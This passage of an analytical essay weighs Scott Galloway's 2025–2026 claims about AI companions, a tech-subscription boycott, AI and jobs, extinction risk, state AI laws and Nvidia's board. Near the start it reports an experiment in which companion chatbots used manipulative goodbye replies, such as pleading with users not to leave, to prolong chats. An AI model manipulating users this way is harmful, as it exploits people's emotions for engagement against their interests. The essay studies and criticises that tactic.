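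The researchers then tested whether the pressure keeps people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its reply. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds. When it used the line that Galloway quotes, begging the user not to leave because it exists solely for them, they stayed for 42 seconds, the shortest time of the five manipulative replies.

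This experiment does show that the replies caused people to stay longer. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. But the extra minute is weak evidence that companies can profit by prolonging loneliness, which the experiment didn't measure. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and complain about it, so companies that use them may lose customers.

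### Whether young men are the main users

Young men seem to use romantic chatbots more than young women, but the gap is moderate. In a survey published in 2025 by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, 31% of American men aged 18 to 29 said they had chatted with an AI romantic partner, against 23% of women that age. Among teenagers, AI companions of all kinds are too widely used to be mainly a male habit. According to the American Institute for Boys and Men's *Synthetic companions, real risks*, about three in four US teenagers have tried one and around half use one regularly, which can mean only a few times a month. More worryingly, one in five spend at least as much time with AI companions as with human friends.

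The Character.AI studies also don't show a problem specific to men. In the first survey, men were no more likely than women to use the service mainly for companionship, and they reported slightly higher well-being. Single people were a little less likely than people in relationships to say they used it mainly for companionship, the opposite of what Galloway's account of lonely single men would predict. A year later, the men were using chatbots somewhat more for companionship than the women were, but they didn't use them more intensively or confide in them more. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, women socialised less than men after four weeks, though the researchers called that analysis exploratory.

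Galloway's own newsletter mentioned in September 2025 that millions of Chinese women were downloading AI boyfriends. He may still be right that young men are lonelier or have fewer people to turn to, and if so, the same chatbot could harm them more. But that would be an argument about isolated people, and a rule or warning aimed at men would reach only some of them. One reader of *Love Algorithmically*, a woman in her seventies, objected that she had seen her brothers and her son struggle for reasons unrelated to AI.

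### Two claims about how people use AI

In the same essay, Galloway wrote that the "top use of gen AI today is therapy and companionship". This matches a 2025 ranking in *Harvard Business Review* that Marc Zao-Sanders compiled from posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora. Forum posts show what people find worth discussing, which isn't necessarily what they use AI for most.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a sample of actual messages instead. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of them, while practical guidance, writing and searching for information accounted for nearly 80%. Galloway's claim is therefore wrong about ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. But the study doesn't cover Character.AI or Replika, for which companionship is much of the product. People were also sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025,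 so even 1.9% is nearly 50 million a day.

Galloway has also said that the share of ChatGPT prompts about work fell from 47% to 27% between 2022 and 2025. The percentages are correct, but the starting date is wrong. Gizmodo reports that the 47% figure is for June 2024, so the fall took about a year. Over that year, the number of work messages grew by a factor of 3.4, but their share fell because the number of other messages grew by a factor of 8.

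The share kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). But according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), these figures cover only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts or its programming tool, Codex, so they probably understate business use. The growth in personal use also includes recipes, homework and health questions, so it isn't evidence that people are replacing their friends with ChatGPT.

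### No companions for under-18s

Galloway concluded that nobody under 18 should have access to an AI companion. He wanted age-gating, which checks users' ages and bars those below a set age, and pointed out that society already sets age limits for pornography, alcohol and military service. He also cited New York's law on AI companions, the first in the US, as a sign that policymakers had come to believe the dangers outweigh the benefits.

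New York's law is much milder than his proposal. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person, but it doesn't bar anyone from using AI companions. California adopted similar requirements three days after his essay appeared. Its law adds protections for users a company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break every three hours and limits on sexual content. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he thought it might keep minors from using AI tools at all.

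The proposal nearest to Galloway's is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced later that month. It would ban AI companions for minors and make companies check every user's age. Britain announced a narrower plan in June 2026. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues explain that it would allow only adults to use chatbots that simulate sexual relationships. They welcome the attention to online risks but argue that young people have bigger worries about AI. China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 that would also protect adults. Its draft required companies to get a parent's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, send any user a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and act when a user showed signs of dependence.

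Character.AI acted before any of these bans became law. Less than three weeks after Galloway's essay, and a year after Setzer's mother sued, it announced that under-18s would no longer be able to hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Toppo called the step unprecedented. The full restriction took effect on 25 November 2025 (Blashki, 2025, *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*). The decision shows that a company can give up its youngest customers without a law requiring it, but Character.AI was under pressure from lawsuits, and its competitors could still take those customers.

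Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows the privacy risk of confiding in a chatbot, because the records of users' conversations became something to sell. The company announced the bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that adults' data will go to the buyer but that the accounts and data of under-18s will not.

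Age checks would add to such records. To keep children out, a company has to check adults too, by asking for an identity document, estimating age from a face or inferring it from behaviour. Galloway doesn't discuss this in the essay. It is also unclear whether the checks would work. In notes to an episode of the podcast Keen On America, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein argues that the internet has no effective age verification. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* nonetheless offers a defence of a ban, comparing companions to medical products, which regulators keep off the market when they are harmful.

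A ban would also have to define a companion. A definition limited to apps sold as companions would not cover ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case. But if the ban covered any chatbot that a teenager might confide in, it could take away a widely used study aid, since tutoring and teaching make up about a tenth of ChatGPT's messages. A rule about how chatbots behave could avoid the need for a definition by forbidding any chatbot to tell a minor that it has feelings for them or to plead with them to stay.

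Some lonely teenagers might lose a source of comfort. The Harvard experiments make that a reasonable worry, although most research on benefits and harms has studied adults. Galloway accepts that AI companionship "could do a lot of good" but thinks that companies will put growth and profit first. For minors, his case doesn't depend on proof that companions do harm on average. Society sets age limits for other products because children are worse at judging risks, and a company that profits from a child's attachment is poorly placed to judge those risks for the child.

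His remedy does least for young men, the group he talks about most. It would not affect a 22-year-old who spends his evenings with an AI girlfriend, and Galloway's own avatar was already meant to exclude minors when he decided it was too dangerous for young men. For adults, he proposes ways to bring people together. In the September newsletter, he called for mandatory national service after high school and supported public spending on community centres, pools and parks. He also repeated his advice that young people should go out and drink more, because he considers isolation a greater danger to a 25-year-old than alcohol.

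## Boycott, jobs and superintelligence: his positions in 2026

On 30 January 2026, Galloway asked Americans to cancel technology subscriptions for a month to protest the Trump administration. Federal agents had killed two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during an immigration crackdown in Minnesota, and he wanted Trump to withdraw the masked agents from American cities.

In *Resist and Unsubscribe*, Galloway (2026) argued that Trump ignores protests but responds to markets. Trump had paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after turmoil in the bond market, and in January 2026 he dropped a threat against European countries over Greenland after share prices fell. Trump listened to technology executives, and Galloway thought that even a small drop in their companies' growth would alarm them. In October, Galloway had warned that the US economy depended on a few AI stocks. He now wanted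 to use that dependence as leverage and accepted that doing so would cause some economic pain.

The campaign's website linked to the cancellation pages of ten companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix, OpenAI, Paramount+, Uber and X (Stoller, 2026, *Your spend as a ‘weapon’*). It also named eight companies, including AT&T, Dell and FedEx, that Galloway accused of helping ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In his launch column, Galloway suggested starting with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic isn't one of the ten.

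### How a cancelled subscription is supposed to hurt

Galloway argues that when customers cancel, a highly valued company loses far more in market value than in sales. His main example, in *The Algebra of Resistance* (2026), is a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month, or $240 a year. OpenAI was about to raise money at a valuation of $850 billion, 42.5 times its revenue of $20 billion. Multiplying $240 by 42.5 gives $10,200, so he estimated that each cancellation takes about $10,000 off OpenAI's value.

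This calculation applies the average multiple to every dollar of revenue. Investors pay 42 times revenue because they expect OpenAI to grow very fast, and one cancellation doesn't change that expectation. OpenAI was also a private company, so it had no daily share price that could fall.

Galloway had better evidence from companies that disappointed investors. T-Mobile lost $12 billion of market value in after-hours trading when it reported 30,000 fewer new phone subscribers than analysts expected. That is $400,000 for each missing subscriber, far more than a phone customer will ever pay, so investors were probably reacting to what the shortfall implied about future growth. Other news in the same results may also have contributed to the drop. A boycott could work the same way, but only if it was large enough to show up in a company's results.

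Galloway's boycott probably fell short of the 2% drop in OpenAI's revenue that he wrote would make a difference. About 40 million people paid for ChatGPT, so a 2% drop would take at least 800,000 cancellations. His website had more than 1.5 million visits in 21 days, and he assumed that 5% of them led someone to cancel a subscription, which makes 75,000 people. Even if all of them had cancelled ChatGPT, that would be less than a tenth of the number required.

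He estimated that the campaign had cost the companies a quarter of a billion dollars in market value. According to Stoller, the website's running total assumes that each person who cancels takes away $30 a month. For 75,000 people that comes to $27 million a year, so the estimate also depends on multiplying lost revenue by about ten. The 5% is an assumption, higher than the 2 to 4% that he gives for many online shops, and Fortune did not verify the total. Even if the total is right, it is small compared with the more than $350 billion that Microsoft alone lost in one day that January, after its cloud growth slowed by a percentage point.

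In late February, Galloway called the campaign a "modest-to-tangible success". He had heard that staff at the companies were discussing it in product meetings and the cafeteria, but that their boards were not. He conceded that it had not yet made chief executives stand up to Trump, and he didn't credit it with any change in immigration policy. AI companies kept growing quickly.

He acknowledged that most economic strikes fail. One of the successes he cited was the wave of Disney cancellations after the company suspended Jimmy Kimmel's show. Disney could end that boycott by putting Kimmel back on the air, which it did. Apple and OpenAI can't withdraw immigration agents and could only lobby a president who, as Galloway himself says, punishes executives who oppose him.

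The campaign was better evidence for his complaint about market concentration. Meta and Google rejected its advertisements as political, yet Instagram, Facebook and Google sent it more visitors than any other source. Galloway left Instagram off his boycott list at the launch because he needed it to publicize the campaign. He also used ChatGPT and Claude to estimate what his free publicity was worth.

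### "Apocalypse No"

By May 2026, Galloway was criticizing the prediction that AI will cause mass unemployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that half of entry-level jobs in technology, law, consulting and finance could vanish within five years. In Prof G Media's *Apocalypse No*, published on 8 May, Galloway replied that such forecasts help AI companies attract capital and justify their spending. "Fear is the product," he wrote. "Capital is the outcome." He had made the same argument about forecasts of extinction in *Techno-Narcissism*.

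His evidence came mainly from technology companies. US technology employment rose from 8.7 million in 2020 to 9.6 million in 2023 and then stayed flat. Meta's 10% cut would return it to its 2021 headcount. After its layoffs, Microsoft would still have 47% more workers than in the year before the pandemic. Oracle had dismissed 18% of its staff, which Galloway attributed to the cost of its data centres, saying it was "trading people for chips". He thought companies were blaming AI for cuts caused by inflation, tariffs and earlier over-hiring.

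In *Corporate Ozempic* in 2024, he argued nearly the reverse, that companies were replacing staff with AI and hiding it. Under either theory, he can discount what executives say about layoffs.

Fear and reassurance about jobs can both suit people with money in AI. The day before Galloway's column appeared, Fortune reported that the venture capital firm a16z, a large investor in AI, had called the job apocalypse "unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history". Reassurance also suits Galloway's training company, Section. The Prof G Pod's *Regulating AI, Future-Proof Jobs, and Who's Accountable When It Fails* (2025) advised office workers to become skilled with AI, for example by having 100 conversations a day with it, rather than fear replacement.

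### His three scenarios

In Galloway's first scenario, the AI bubble bursts and causes a recession. Employers tend to cut obsolete jobs during downturns, not when a technology makes them obsolete. Ernie Tedeschi, the chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found this pattern among travel agents, whose jobs disappeared in the dot-com bust rather than in the boom that put travel booking online. Many never came back. AI could therefore destroy jobs even if it proves a poor investment.

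In the second scenario, AI delivers what its makers promise, but slowly enough for workers to adapt. Galloway relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper. The electronic spreadsheet arrived in 1979, and over the next 40 years the number of accountants quadrupled after adjustment for population growth. Whether AI has a similar effect depends on how much extra work customers want. If AI halves the labour in an audit, accountants keep all their jobs only if clients buy twice as many audits. Galloway believes that demand for analysis and oversight will grow enough, and he cites programmers who expect small firms to commission software they could never afford before.

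In the third scenario, the frightening one, AI displaces workers in every industry faster than new jobs appear, governments do little, and a "permanent underclass" forms. Galloway says belief in this scenario is common in Silicon Valley and calls it "a consensual hallucination". He replies that social unrest usually comes from people who have jobs and still go hungry, and that America already has many of them. That is a reasonable point about inequality, but it doesn't show that the third scenario is unlikely. He gives no probability for any of the three scenarios.

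The column is much less alarming than his October 2025 scenario, in which success for the AI companies would eliminate 10 million white-collar jobs within two years. In October he counted only the jobs that AI would remove, but by May he also expected companies to reinvest their savings and create new ones. He still expected some losses, and *Scott Galloway and Steven Bartlett* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave around the same time, reports that he predicted a "V-shaped" dip in customer service and entry-level legal work. But a loss of 10 million jobs in two years would be close to the third scenario, so he had gone from treating such a loss as one of two likely outcomes to dismissing it.

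### What the employment figures show

The data so far support him on the size of the job losses. In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, reported that US white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That loss, over more than three years, is 7% of the 10 million in his October scenario.

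But the same report exposes a weakness in his evidence. Axios' account of it, *1m+ missing jobs*, explains that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and that the gap comes from people employers never hired. Galloway looked at layoffs, headcounts and an unemployment rate near 4%. A company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and a graduate who takes a job in a café doesn't count as unemployed. Galloway described a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, but he found this reassuring.

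The report names AI only as a possible cause. White-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT's launch, when few companies could have replaced many people with it. The early losses therefore probably had other causes, including the over-hiring Galloway mentions. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doesn't expect a permanent idle class either, according to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*. But she considers the balance between jobs lost and jobs created deeply uncertain, and worries about how little support the US gives people who lose their jobs.

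### The objection about judgement

Several readers of Prof G Media objected that history is a poor guide to AI. One wrote that earlier machines replaced muscle, memory or calculation and left judgement to people, while AI companies are trying to automate judgement. Another thought Galloway was treating the faults of current systems as permanent. A third said he had already used Claude for a job a consultant would have charged $1,000 to do, and that his wife had lost her work as a freelance copy editor to ChatGPT.

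AI has improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Galloway answers in the column that the open question is whether AI disrupts work faster than the economy can recover. Adoption is slower than invention because companies have to reorganise, find the money and satisfy regulators. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Slow adoption gives workers time, but that helps only if there are new jobs that people do better or more cheaply than AI. Spreadsheets increased the demand for accountants because somebody still had to decide what the numbers meant. If AI can make those decisions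 too, cheaper audits could lead to many more audits without increasing the number of accountants.

### Extinction risk

In September 2026 the debate returned to extinction when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months and warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that Coxon hadn't explained what anyone should do about it. Amodei then published an essay calling for leading AI companies to slow down. President Trump rejected calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

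Galloway (2026) responded on 18 September in *Oppenheimer, Inc*. He admitted that he didn't know what was going on, but accepted that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, carries a "non-zero chance" of causing human extinction in the near future. He relied on Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI. Hinton thinks it is as crazy to say that everything will be fine as to say that AI will inevitably take over.

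"Non-zero" is a weak claim because it could mean one in a million or one in five, and those chances call for very different policies. It is still a change from 2023, when he mostly dismissed such warnings. It also creates a problem for his view of jobs, which he repeated in the same column by calling the job apocalypse "bullshit". A machine that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks could do most office work. If it might arrive soon, the history of spreadsheets is a poor guide to what would follow. He could argue that superintelligence is possible but unlikely and that ordinary AI will remain a tool, but then the third scenario deserves the same "non-zero" chance.

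Galloway's main argument is that a few companies collect enormous gains from AI and leave the public to suffer any harm. He wrote that nobody would have let Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, raise venture capital in 1946 and sell nuclear weapons to Procter & Gamble. This argument is stronger than his theory that the founders' warnings are marketing, because it doesn't depend on whether those warnings are sincere.

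He weighed the danger against AI's medical benefits. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills about 350,000 Americans a year, and doctors often recognise it too late. The Cleveland Clinic used an AI model to detect it earlier, which helped cut its sepsis death rate by 41%. Galloway calculated that the same tool could save more than 140,000 lives a year nationwide, which assumes every hospital would achieve the same improvement. He also mentioned AI-designed antibiotics and a system that can detect pancreatic cancer up to three years earlier. A government could still keep many of these benefits if it restricted the most powerful models, because a tool that detects sepsis isn't superintelligence.

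### The founders' warnings

Galloway found it "obnoxious and unhelpful" that founders were "suddenly concerned" about AI after it made them billionaires. He compared them to a Dr Frankenstein who begs others to control his monster while he builds new ones. The timing does invite suspicion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, had suggested a possible slowdown days after filing to go public in June. But Amodei's concern wasn't sudden, since he had signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, along with Altman and Bengio.

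The two men's positions are close. Amodei told CBS that the risk was real but that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would sacrifice medical breakthroughs. 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* describes Amodei's own plan in three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies and observe how they train and run their models. The companies would then agree on safety standards and perhaps on the pace of releases, and the government would take part in those talks.

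Galloway has a good reason to want laws instead of promises. According to JBizNews, he said technology leaders publicly ask for taxes and regulation, then "deploy thousands of lawyers" against both. His old worry about concentration also applies to Amodei's second step. An agreement among the leading companies to release products more slowly could make AI safer, but it could equally protect those companies from competition.

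### The rules he wants and the rules that exist

Galloway wants to ban AI companions for under-18s, but he has been much less clear about how to regulate superintelligence. In *Oppenheimer, Inc.* he says regulation should "mitigate the risks but reap the rewards", but he proposes no test, licence or penalty to achieve this. In February he had called for "thoughtful, sensible regulations" in an interview on CNN's politics programme, and the network's *The economics of AI outweigh ethics for tech CEOs, business leader says* (2026) mentions no particular rule either.

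Three states have more specific laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

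New York's revenue threshold spares small competitors the cost of complying, so it avoids the problem that made Galloway distrust Altman's licensing plan in 2023. The laws do less about his complaint that companies leave the public to bear the risk. They rely mostly on disclosure, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Making developers pay for the harm their models cause would fit his argument better, but he hasn't spelled out such a rule for superintelligence.

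### Nvidia's board

In November Galloway turned from the companies that build AI models to Nvidia, which supplies most of their chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had told a conference in September that AI developers should "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang resigned two months later amid concerns about national security.

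Galloway (2026), in *Spy vs. AI*, blamed Nvidia's board for weak oversight. The average director had served for almost 15 years, nearly twice the usual tenure at large US companies. Apart from Huang, half had joined when Nvidia still made chips for video games, and three had served since 1993 and become billionaires from their Nvidia shares. None of the directors had significant experience in national security or had run another S&P 500 company. Galloway thought such a board would approve whatever the chief executive wanted.

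Long service and large shareholdings can also make directors knowledgeable and careful, and Nvidia's shareholders had done extraordinarily well under this board. But Galloway is worried about the country, which directors aren't appointed to serve. He argues that America has staked its economy, its technological lead and its security on AI, and that all three depend on Nvidia. He cites research showing that revenue fell by about 40% within five years at companies targeted by commercial espionage. If a rival stole Nvidia's secrets, the damage could spread well beyond Nvidia's shareholders. Directors with security experience might make such a theft less likely, but the country would depend on Nvidia just as much unless the chip market became more competitive.

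A week later, in *There Is No (Business) God*, Galloway (2026) argued that Americans had let the checks on technology leaders and the president lapse because they worship powerful founders. He thinks people treat technology as a religion, and as evidence he repeated his doubtful claim that therapy and companionship are the top use of AI. In *Scott Galloway Doesn't Understand the People He's Talking About*, Sexton (2026) replied that Galloway misunderstands what motivates technology billionaires.

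About 200,000 people had signed a petition to bring Huang back. Galloway answered that no leader is indispensable, noting that Apple's shares had risen to 23 times their price since Steve Jobs handed the company to Tim Cook. But Apple is a favourable example. General Electric, by contrast, lost most of its market value in the two decades after Jack Welch retired. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply by the time Galloway wrote, but a few weeks of trading can't show whether the company needs Huang. If it does, that would be another reason to worry about how much the country depends on Nvidia.
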